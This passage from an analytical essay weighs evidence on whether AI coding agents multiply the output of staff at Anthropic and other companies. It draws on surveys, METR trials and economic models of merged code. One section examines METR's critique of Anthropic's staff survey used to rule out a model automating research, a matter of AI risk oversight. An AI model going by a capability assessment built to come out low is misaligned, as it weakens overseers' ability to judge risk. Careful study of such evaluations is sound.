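He was wrong about programmers in general. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed people who did. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes. At Google, which had its own models and a strong incentive to use them, the figure was 50% that autumn. On GitHub, agents were starting 17% of pull requests when the second deadline arrived.

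Amodei's forecast was much more accurate at his own company. In October 2025 he said that the 90% prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. That may be right if he included scripts and experiments. By the stricter measure, Anthropic reported only "more than 80%" in May 2026, eight months after the deadline for 90% and two months after AI was supposed to be writing essentially everything. He seems to have expected other programmers to follow his colleagues within months. Many are now doing so, but at least a year later than he predicted.

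### What else raises the numbers

Engineers have a good reason to use coding agents, which is that the agents are useful. Several other things also push the figures up.

Price hardly limits how much staff at AI companies use their models. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Johnston and colleagues call OpenAI an "unusually favorable environment" for agents, with no limits on use, enthusiastic managers and colleagues who share what they learn. Nearly all of OpenAI's active staff use Codex each week, while 17.3% of people with business accounts at other organisations had used it in the past four weeks.

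Part of that gap must come from the kinds of people these organisations employ, since many of them have no software to write. But staffing can't explain all of it, because the average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI also does most of their AI work in Codex. Free use probably inflates the figures for tokens and running time more than those for merged code, because an engineer can start ten agents on a whim, but a person or a program still has to accept their code before it is merged.

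Employers can also require people to use AI, as the Claude Code team does. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Microsoft executive Julia Liuson had told managers that using AI was "no longer optional" and should count in performance reviews. It reported later that year that Meta would judge its staff partly on what they achieved with AI. Where such rules apply, the share of staff who use a tool partly reflects compliance with them. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the code.

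The share of AI-written code also rises when new people start to program. At OpenAI, staff in non-technical jobs now send changes to the data infrastructure team. Emma Tang, who runs the team, says in Every's *Inside OpenAI’s race to redesign software development* that some of them submit programs built on Flink, a system for analysing streams of data, without knowing Flink at all. AI writes practically all of that code. This raises the company's percentage even though no engineer has given any work to a model, and Tang's engineers have to maintain the code.

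Finally, a high number helps sell the product. At the conference where Cherny gave his figure of 100%, he advised companies to compare the cost of Claude Code with an engineer's pay rather than with a $20-a-month coding assistant. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* remarks that Anthropic was selling Claude as a productivity revolution while it published its figures. Constantin points out that every number in OpenAI's study came from OpenAI, which may soon want to go public.

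These motives are a reason to ask how a company calculated its figures, but they don't make the figures false. Anthropic, for example, chose to publish the lower of its two percentages, in an article that calls for a way to slow AI development.

### A software company that builds no models

Free tokens and the wish to sell models probably don't explain most of these figures, because a company with neither reports a similar one. Honeycomb sells software that helps engineers find faults in their systems, and it buys its AI from others. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that at least 82.6% of the company's new lines of code in June 2026 came from pull requests in which AI had a recorded part, about the same as Anthropic's share a month earlier.

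Honeycomb's figures for AI use vary with the measure. In its data up to April 2026, 95% of engineers used AI, and AI was involved in 63% of pull requests and 75% of new lines of code. The company treats the last two figures as minimums because its records rely mainly on a label that Claude Code adds to its work, and so miss a lot of AI use. One of the heaviest users had switched the label off and used 199 million tokens in 30 days with no changes credited to AI. When the company searched 7,952 pull requests, it found AI involvement in several hundred that its records had missed.

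Honeycomb's method can also overstate how much code AI wrote, because it counts every line in a pull request if AI had a part anywhere in its history, including lines that a person typed. The 82.6% is therefore a minimum for code that AI helped with, but not necessarily for code that AI wrote. Anthropic's figure covers lines attributed to Claude, so the two companies may be less alike than their percentages suggest.

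In August 2025, Honeycomb's founders asked everyone at the company to try to double their productivity within a year. AI's share of new lines of code still fell to 8% by October, from a peak of 18% in June, because engineers tried the models of the time and found them not worth using. The share rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, from 18% in January to 46% in February and 65% in March. The number of people using Claude Code barely changed in those months (59, 63 and 64), but the average user went from 21 sessions a month to 70. A founder's letter in January and a move towards new projects probably helped too, but the timing suggests that a better model had more effect than the productivity target.

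Honeycomb is an enthusiastic user of AI, and the Sonar survey and GitHub's data suggest that most companies are well behind it. But Honeycomb's example shows that a customer using models anyone can buy can, within months, have AI write as large a share of its code as an AI developer does.

The two companies differ much more in how often they let an agent work alone. In April 2026 Honeycomb introduced a bot that writes a change after somebody gives it a ticket or mentions it in a review, with no person steering the coding. In June the bot produced 8.4% of merged changes. In July Claude Tag, which also works from requests and bug reports, was landing 65% of the Claude Code product team's pull requests. Anthropic's figure covers one team while Honeycomb's covers a whole engineering department, and Wu says that colleagues often join a Claude Tag session to steer it. These differences probably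 don't explain the whole gap.

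## Do the people inside work faster, and can their estimates be trusted?

A company can have models write most of its code without getting much more done. Engineers may lose the time they save to correcting the code, or spend it on work nobody needed. The important measure for the research loop is researcher uplift, which is how many times more useful work a researcher produces with AI than without it. Nobody can observe this directly, because no researcher can live the same month both with and without the models. AI companies have therefore mostly asked their staff to estimate it.

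### What Anthropic's staff reported in August 2025

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and an analysis of 200,000 Claude Code sessions from February and August of that year. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They estimated that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%, and 14% said it had more than doubled their productivity.

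Most of the reported gain was extra output. For almost every kind of task, people said they spent slightly less time and produced much more. A few spent much longer than before, some because they were cleaning up code Claude had written that they didn't fully understand, and others because they kept working on problems they would once have abandoned.

The staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, that is roughly a sixth of all their work. It included interactive dashboards, documentation and small repairs that nobody had got round to. Some was closer to the company's main business. The team that handles the first stage of Claude's training used over half its Claude Code sessions to build new features, much of which involved running extra experiments.

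More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Some may have taken the phrase to mean work that needed no checking, and others work that needed only a quick look. In interviews, people said they handed over tasks that were easy to check, self-contained or dull. They kept most design decisions and anything that depended on knowing the organisation.

The sessions show staff giving Claude longer jobs. Between February and August, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 in the average session, while human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of sessions spent on new features rose from 14% to 37%. But Anthropic's sampling reveals only changes in the mix of work, so these figures can't show whether people finished more of it. As rough support for the 50% estimate, Anthropic cites a 67% rise in merged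 pull requests per engineer per day when its engineers adopted Claude Code, but that count ignores the size of each change.

Several features of the survey probably pushed the estimates up. Anthropic advertised it in internal Slack channels, which brought in 68 people, and messaged 207 more, of whom 64 replied. People with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to answer. The form, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, begins by asking for the respondent's name, so respondents were rating their employer's product under their own names. The productivity question offered six answers for different sizes of gain and only one for a loss.

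The highest answer on the form was also a gain of "more than 100%", so people who got just over twice as much done had to tick the same box as people who got ten times as much done. This would pull the average down if many people had gains that large, though few reported them in August 2025.

### The poll that produced a figure of four

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model not available to the public. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output as they would have without any AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

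A 50% gain is 1.5 times the output, so the reported uplift had more than doubled in seven months. A better model presumably explains part of the rise, but Anthropic had also asked a different group a different question, and nobody could have answered "four times" on the August form.

Anthropic expects that the true figure for March was "somewhat lower". Many respondents may not have thought hard about the exact definition or their own biases, and experiments by the evaluator METR have shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The company still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI than without it.

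Anthropic's staff have also overrated Mythos Preview in specific cases. The model's system card, which reports Anthropic's tests of it, describes claims from the first weeks of internal use that the model had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than claimed or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Researchers can easily misjudge a month's work too, since they can misjudge a single result even with all the records available.

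Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that the system card left the figure undefined. Redwood, a non-profit organisation that works on AI safety, points out that "four times" could mean quite different things:

- The company would do equally well if everyone worked four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, but had no AI.
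- It would do equally well with four times as many similar people and no AI. This is a much weaker claim, since a larger staff can't speed up steps that have to happen in order.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

Redwood's own guess for the first of these is about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It has low confidence in both numbers, which are based on judgement, not measurement. Anthropic has since published more about the poll's method in the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7.

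### What happened when METR timed developers

The main experimental reason to doubt self-reports is a METR trial with data from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on their own existing projects. The developers described each task in advance, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for that task, and the developers recorded how long it took. Because the assignment was random, a difference in average time between the two groups of tasks should reflect the use of AI and not the choice of task.

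Tasks took developers 19% longer when METR allowed them to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to its February update on this research (METR, 2026). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, so their estimates were off by around 40 percentage points.

That slowdown was measured in early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how fast anyone works with the agents of late 2026. The developers' mistake about their own speed is less likely to be out of date, because better models don't obviously make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them. Anthropic suggests that its staff may do better than METR's developers because they have learned which tasks to delegate. The conditions that slowed METR's developers, such as working in large codebases they already knew well, resemble those of the tasks Anthropic's staff keep for themselves,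 so delegation may explain some of the difference. But METR allowed AI without requiring it, so its developers could also have chosen not to use it when it didn't help.

Nobody knows how large the error was in Anthropic's poll, but we can calculate the effect of an error like that of METR's developers. Producing four times as much output means doing each piece of work in 25% of the time it would take without AI. If the respondents were wrong by the same 40 percentage points, each piece would really take 65% of the time, and their output would be about 1.5 times what it was without AI. If their error was instead the same in proportion, their output would be about 2.7 times as high. These figures are only illustrations, since the error could easily vary with the people, the tools and the work.

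### Why developers no longer want to be in the control group

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, which collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group. This time, the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, because the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

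METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. The trial needed developers who would work with or without AI as assigned, and more and more of them would not. Some declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20, because he would lose more than two days if he were assigned to work without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saved the most time, and many of the developers who expected the most from it.

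The trial had other problems too. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Others let an agent run while they worked on something else, so it was unclear how much time to count for each task. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR concluded from conversations with participants that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it considered the trial only very weak evidence of how much.

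The original trial already had some of this selection. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, or large open-ended projects that were harder to describe in advance. AI might have helped more with these, so the 19% figure is fair for the tasks people submitted but may overstate the slowdown across all their work. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result even three months later.

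Such a trial would be even harder to run at an AI company, because banning AI on half of a team's tasks for a month would mean giving up a lot of work.

### How a week can be four times faster and only 1.5 times better

Even an accurate estimate of time saved can exaggerate uplift, because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. In a May note on this problem, METR (2026) distinguishes between uplift on the tasks people would have done before AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of what they produce.

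Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. Before AI, she spent 20 hours writing code for experiments and 20 hours reading, meeting people and deciding what to do next. AI halves her coding time and changes nothing else, which frees 10 hours. She uses them to have an agent build ten extra charts and small tools, each of which takes her an hour but would have taken 12 hours by hand.

| Work in the new week | Hours with AI | Hours without AI |
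|---|---|---|
| Code for experiments | 10 | 20 |
| Reading, meetings and decisions | 20 | 20 |
| Ten extra charts and tools | 10 | 120 |
| Total | 40 | 160 |

Suppose AI cuts the time an employee needs for her usual week's work from 40 hours to 30, an uplift of 1.33, and she spends the other 10 hours on extra tasks that would have taken 120 hours without AI. If somebody asks how long this week's work would have taken without AI, she can truthfully answer 160 hours, or four times as long. If the extra tasks are together worth half as much as her usual week's work, the value of her work has risen by a factor of 1.5. If they are worth only a tenth as much, the factor is 1.1, and she would have done better to spend the 10 hours on her usual work, but her answer would still be 160 hours.

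METR shows that uplift in value generally lies between the uplift on the tasks people did before AI and the uplift on the tasks they do with it, as long as people choose their tasks sensibly and know how much AI speeds up each one. Those two uplifts can be far apart even if nobody does anything trivial. In one of METR's examples, a document takes an hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of an eight-hour day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the worker needs some of both. Without AI, the best choice is four documents and 0.8 of a pull request, with a value of about 1.8. With AI, it is four of each, with a value of 4. The old day's tasks would take 4.8 hours with AI, an uplift of 1.67. The new day's tasks would take 24 hours without it, an uplift of 3. Value rises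 by a factor of 2.24.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that somebody does only because AI has made it easy, and that is worth much less than the time it would once have taken. A case from Anthropic shows how hard it can be to value such tasks. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Reducing these errors may have been well worth doing, but if nobody would ever have spent four years on it, the company has not gained four years of useful work.

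In its March poll, Anthropic partly guarded against this by asking about the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway. But people can also do extra work within a project, such as more charts or tests. METR makes a similar point about studies of chatbot users, noting that within any broad category of work, people shift towards the particular tasks that AI does fastest.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, to see whether the distinction between speed and value matters in practice. One question was about speed and three were about value. One of the value questions was how long it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. The median answer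 was 3 times for speed and, depending on the question, 1.4 to 2 times for value.

People also find value hard to judge. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Looking back, respondents also thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during the trial in which it slowed developers down. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. They may have learned from the trial to be realistic, or overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so self-selection is a bigger problem for this survey than it was for Anthropic's.

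METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have been answering about the tasks they do now, which would inflate their estimates. METR's own results suggest that this could account for a good part of the fourfold estimate, although the wording of the March poll should have reduced the effect.

### A survey with a reason to come out low

Anthropic also uses staff surveys to judge whether a model is becoming dangerous, and in that case it has an interest in low estimates of the model's abilities. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher there, and therefore posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this survey could not support such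 a strong conclusion.

The key question was whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% gave the same answer as one who put it at zero. METR wanted an option for less than 1%. Staff were told at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use the results to rule a stricter safety level in or out. A table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low estimate.

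Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five, but not the people whose answers implied less risk, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in Anthropic's summaries of these conversations. But it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

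METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research. It also published a second version of its review, which allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make to the report's account of the survey. Anthropic would say that one person had not directly answered and would describe the software improvements as "modest", but these changes would not fix the survey's questions.

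For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. The company said it suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but this time it published the answers without doing so. Publishing the original answers is better practice, though 18 people is still a small group. The results look odd beside the March poll, because researchers who say that a model quadruples their output mostly don't believe it could do a junior colleague's job. Both can be true, since a tool can save a lot of time and still need somebody to check its work and decide what it should do next.

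### What a better measurement would look like

Self-reports of uplift are probably too high on balance. People count extra tasks as saving the full time they would take by hand, and they misremember how fast they used to be. They may also have become slower at working without AI. Some of Anthropic's staff told interviewers that their skills were fading, and one employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Comparing such a person's speed with and without AI would overstate the uplift, because some of the difference would come from their lost skill.

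Session logs don't rely on memory, but estimates based on them are also biased upward. METR (2026) estimated time savings from the Claude Code transcripts of seven of its technical staff, and warned that the result probably overstated their total uplift. The transcripts left out the work people did without AI. The estimates also assumed that an experienced engineer would otherwise have done each task by hand, but the person assigned the task was often a specialist who would have been faster.

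Recent trials, by contrast, underestimate the speedup because they miss the people and tasks that benefit most. Questions about speed can also miss other gains, such as better work or a valuable project that nobody could have attempted before. The small savings in METR's latest trial are therefore not a reliable estimate for an AI company. For Anthropic's researchers in March 2026, an uplift of around two is more plausible than four. It fits the upper end of METR's value survey and lies between the two corrections for overconfidence above, but the evidence doesn't rule out 1.5 or 3. Models have improved since, so today's figure is probably higher.

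A company could do much better than a quick poll. METR advises asking about value, defining it carefully, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. Redwood would prefer fewer respondents who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means, ideally with an outside organisation asking the questions. A company could combine the two by surveying its managers anonymously and interviewing a smaller, well-informed group. It should let people answer with any number instead of giving them a scale with a catch-all option at either end. If it asked the same people the same questions every few months, it could also compare their forecasts with what they later reported.

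Surveys alone won't establish whether AI makes staff faster, so a company would also need experiments that its staff would tolerate. METR suggests short, intensive trials with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants don't choose. An AI company also controls who gets a new model first, so it could give the model to a random half of its teams a month early, then have managers who don't know which teams had it judge the value of what each produced. People would object far less to a month with the previous model than to a month with none. This experiment would measure only the improvement from one model to the next, and teams that share code would blur the comparison, but it would not depend on anyone's memory of working by hand. METR (2026) has also tried to avoid relying on self-reports, by inferring uplift from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge.

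## What does eight times as much code say about research output?

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's article *When AI builds itself*. The article is inconsistent about the baseline. Its introduction compares today's output with 2021–2025, while the main text compares it with 2024 and adds that output per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024. A 2021–2024 baseline is therefore equivalent to a 2024 one. Including 2025, when output was already climbing, would matter a little, since eight times the 2021–2025 average would be perhaps nine times the 2024 level.

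Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It doesn't estimate the size of the overstatement. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined what the figure implies and concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times. Some of his colleagues disagree.

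### The simple version of the model

Suppose a researcher's output, Y, depends on how much code she produces, C, and how much other work she does, W, such as reading, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. Kwa first combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use for a product that needs more than one input:

`Y = C^β × W^(1−β)`

Here β is the share of her time that she spent coding before AI. Let M be the factor by which her code has grown, and U the factor by which her total output has grown, which is her uplift. If she does the same amount of other work as before, W cancels out and leaves:

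`U = M^β`

Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the middle of the answers he gets when he asks people what value is reasonable. With M at 8, uplift is 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.83, well below 8 because each extra piece of code adds less when the amount of thought behind it stays the same.

The answer depends a lot on β, and Kwa is very uncertain about its value. Uplift would be 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time on code, and about 3.5 if they used to spend 60%.

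Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with code, which is pessimistic. If it made people 1.3 times as productive at their other work, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the March poll in which Anthropic's researchers put their own uplift at about four. Code per person that quarter was 5.8 times the old level, so the simple model gives an uplift of 2.4. To reach four, the researchers would also have needed to do about 2.8 times as much of their other work.

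### What if code can replace other work, or can't?

The simple formula uses a fixed value for how well code can substitute for other work, and nobody knows whether that value is correct. Sometimes code is a good substitute. For example, a researcher can write a script that tries two settings instead of thinking hard about which will train a better model. At other times code is useless without other work, as when she has a working experiment but no idea what the results mean.

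Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general function, called CES (constant elasticity of substitution):

`Y = [β × C^ρ + (1−β) × W^ρ]^(1/ρ)`, where `ρ = (σ−1)/σ`

Y, C, W and β mean the same as before. The new term, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code and other work can replace each other. They are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case more of one helps little without more of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the function reduces to the simple version. ρ is only shorthand to keep the formula readable.

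One more symbol, g, is the speed-up in coding itself, meaning how many times more code a researcher produces in an hour with AI than without it. If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most valuable work, uplift is:

`U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))`

Anthropic hasn't published g. It has published M, which also depends on how much time people spend coding: M is g multiplied by the new coding time and divided by the old. The best division of time gives coding a share of `β × g^(σ−1) / [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]`. Putting that share into the definition of M gives a short equation linking all four quantities:

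`M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)`

With M = 8 and an assumed value of σ, we can solve the two equations for g and U. The table shows Kwa's results, with his time shares converted into hours of a 40-hour week. Before AI, coding took 20 of those hours.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding (g) | Hours spent coding now | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 7 | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 13 | 2.80 |
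| 1 | 8.0 | 20 | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 28 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 33 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 38 | 3.07 |

Uplift barely changes between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, although people divide their working weeks very differently. When code and other work are complements (σ = 0.5), faster coding leads people to move hours into other work. If they still produce eight times as much code in only 7 hours, each of those hours must be 23 times as productive, and the 13 hours saved go into other work. When the two are substitutes (σ = 2), people move hours into coding, so they need a speed-up of only 4.8 to produce the same amount of code. The smaller gain from each hour nearly cancels the effect of spending more hours on coding.

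They cancel so neatly partly by luck. Kwa shows that, near σ = 1, a small change in σ alters the logarithm of uplift by about:

`β × (1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (change in σ)`

where ln is the natural logarithm. The part in square brackets is zero when M is e², or about 7.39, and Anthropic's 8 happens to be close to that. At other values of M, σ matters more. If the true growth in useful code were 2.7-fold, uplift would be about 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and 1.5 at σ = 2. The estimate is therefore robust to σ only as long as the eightfold figure itself is roughly right.

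### Can other work be a strict bottleneck?

One common argument against large uplift is that coding was never the hard part, so faster coding leaves people waiting for ideas and decisions. The strictest form of this argument is the case σ = 0, where every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work.

An eightfold rise in code doesn't fit that case. If every experiment needs one hour of coding and one hour of thought, a 40-hour week produces 20 experiments. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher could produce only 40 experiments, with twice the code, because each would still need an hour of thought. In general, code could grow by a factor of at most 1/(1−β), which is 2 when β is 0.5.

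Kwa argues that σ is probably at least 0.5. If it were lower, Anthropic's staff would have to be producing more than 23 times as much code per hour and spending less than 17% of their time on coding. He finds both implausible.

This argument assumes that people produce only code worth their time. Someone sure that ideas are the bottleneck can accept the eightfold figure and conclude that much of the extra code is waste. If three quarters of all the code were padding, useful code would only have doubled, which a strict bottleneck allows. The figure rules out a strict bottleneck only if most of the new lines are useful.

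### Easy code speeds up more than difficult code

AI probably helps more with a throwaway plotting script than with the code that controls an expensive training run. Kwa's next version separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If AI lets developers write low-stakes code 27 times as fast, they write high-stakes code only 3 times as fast. He also assumes that the two kinds of code are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, because extra plotting scripts do little to replace a working training run.

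Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. To produce eight times as many lines, they would need to write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. They would then shift most of their coding time to high-stakes code, where each line still takes work. Output of low-stakes code would rise about 12-fold and output of high-stakes code about 4-fold. The value of all the code would rise only 6.2-fold, which gives an uplift of 2.49 (the square root of 6.2).

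The result is 2.33 if 90% of coding time used to go to low-stakes code and 2.66 if only 30% did. Kwa rejects shares outside that range. A smaller share would require a speed-up of more than 45 times on easy code, and a larger share would mean that AI researchers hardly ever wrote difficult code. Separating the two kinds of code lowers the estimate, but it stays above two.

### Longer code for the same job

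All these versions treat a line written by Claude as equal to a line written by a person in 2024. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) warns that a team whose lines of code per developer rise by 40% has "measured verbosity, not productivity". An engineer who replaces 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones has improved the program, but she scores badly on this measure.

Kwa takes his estimate of wordiness from METR's randomised trial of early 2025, in which ten developers added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.22 to 2.57, and the models were much older than the ones Anthropic now uses. Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy". If it applied to Anthropic, the eightfold rise would shrink to 4.4-fold. The simple model would then give an uplift of 2.09, and the version with two kinds of code would give 1.84 to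 2.08.

Kwa doubts that wordiness could distort the figure by much more than a factor of two. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the later models don't seem much wordier than the earlier ones, so most of the threefold rise since then must have another cause. The argument is good, but Kwa points out a weakness: people who produce code faster than they can read it will stop trimming it. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck there.

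Studies of pull requests outside Anthropic give some idea of how agents' code differs from people's:

- *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents' pull requests added roughly as many lines as people's but scored 1.87 times as high on a measure of redundancy. People also deleted more lines.
- Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 33,596 pull requests from agents with 6,618 from people. When developers later removed a function or class that an agent had added, they typically did so after 3 days, against 34 days for one that a person had added. A count of merged lines includes both the discarded version and its replacement. But removals were uncommon in both groups (7.3% and 4.1%), so this could inflate the total only slightly.
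- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that Claude's pull requests changed significantly more lines than people's, while those of GitHub's Copilot changed fewer. That could mean that Claude is wordy or that people give it bigger jobs.

None of this can be turned into a correction for Anthropic's code, but it makes a factor well above 1 easy to believe.

### Code that nobody needed

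Even concise code can be nearly worthless. Kwa gives examples of Cadillac tasks at METR, where colleagues have diagrammed every dependency between a project's tasks and redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value. A reader objected that code quality would have to fall a long way for this to be true, even though engineers at good companies are responsible for whatever they merge. But well-written code can pass review and still have little value, as with a dashboard that nobody opens.

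Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's note, combined the two objections. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy as people's and about half of it has hardly any value, then eight times as much code contains only 2.7 times as much useful code (8 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 2), and the simple model gives an uplift of 1.63. Rush still thinks it's plausible that a single researcher's output has doubled, but he objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one measure.

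Kwa replies that his model already partly accounts for low-value code, because the value of extra code falls as people write more of it. He argues that low-value code alone would bring uplift below two only if AI sped people up more than 20-fold on code that they would never have written before and that is worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code. That condition is demanding, and Rush's is easier to meet because it requires only a moderate amount of each problem.

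Figures on finished software are another reason for caution. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, quoted in DeLong's *Programmer "Productivity"*, reports that coders created or edited almost 300% more files but submitted only 150% more work for review and made 30% more full releases. If every release had the same value, a fourfold rise in files would have produced 1.3 times the value. That implies an exponent of about 0.19 in the simple formula, compared with Kwa's 0.5, and Anthropic's eightfold rise would then mean an uplift of only about 1.5. This is probably too low, because a release can contain more than it used to. Merged code has also already passed review, which removes some of the waste that a count of edited files includes.

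### Code that isn't research

Anthropic also writes code for products such as Claude Code, which can be valuable to the company without helping to build the next model. Anthropic doesn't publish what share of its code is for products. As a hypothetical example, if that share had grown from a quarter to half, research code would have grown 5.3-fold instead of eightfold.

The eightfold figure could also be too low, because it leaves out experimental code that nobody merges, and researchers may well have increased their output of that code even more.

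| Assumption | Growth in useful research code | Uplift in the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Every merged line counts | 8 | 2.83 |
| Product code goes from a quarter to half of the total | 5.3 | 2.31 |
| AI's code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.09 |
| Rush's objection | 2.7 | 1.63 |
| Rush's objection and the shift to product code | 1.8 | 1.33 |

People may also write code because they enjoy it. Directing a team of agents can be more fun than planning an experiment, and Kwa accepts that this could lead researchers to spend too much time on code. Suppose a researcher who should spend 20 hours a week on code now spends 30. She produces eight times as much code as before, but her other work has fallen from 20 hours to 10, which a company that counted only her code would miss. In the simple model, her uplift is the square root of 8 × 0.5, or 2 instead of 2.83.

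The number of people in the average matters less. Anthropic's chart counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. If salespeople have started to submit small changes, they lower the average, and the engineers' own output has grown more than eightfold. The average could also have risen without anybody writing more code, if occasional contributors stopped contributing, but Kwa thinks a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

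He also reads the eightfold figure as a mean, although Anthropic writes of the "typical engineer", and a few extreme users can raise a mean. Suppose one person in ten now merges 50 times as much code and everyone else 3.3 times as much. The mean increase in code is still eightfold, but the average uplift is 2.35, because returns diminish quickly when one person merges so much code.

Together, these corrections suggest an uplift of around two. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is right only if most of the new code is about as useful as the old, which is optimistic now that code is so easy to produce. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55, from April, would mean that useful code had grown only 2.4-fold and that about 70% of Anthropic's present output was padding or waste. That seems too pessimistic for the second quarter, though it isn't far from Rush's numbers. An uplift of two is also compatible with Anthropic's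 statement that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace of progress, because that pace depends on research compute as well as labour, as in the formula used in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026).

### What Anthropic could measure

Anthropic could narrow this range considerably with data it has or could easily collect:

- How staff divide their time between code and other work, now and before AI. This would help to establish both β and σ. METR already asks technical workers about their present division of time in its own survey.
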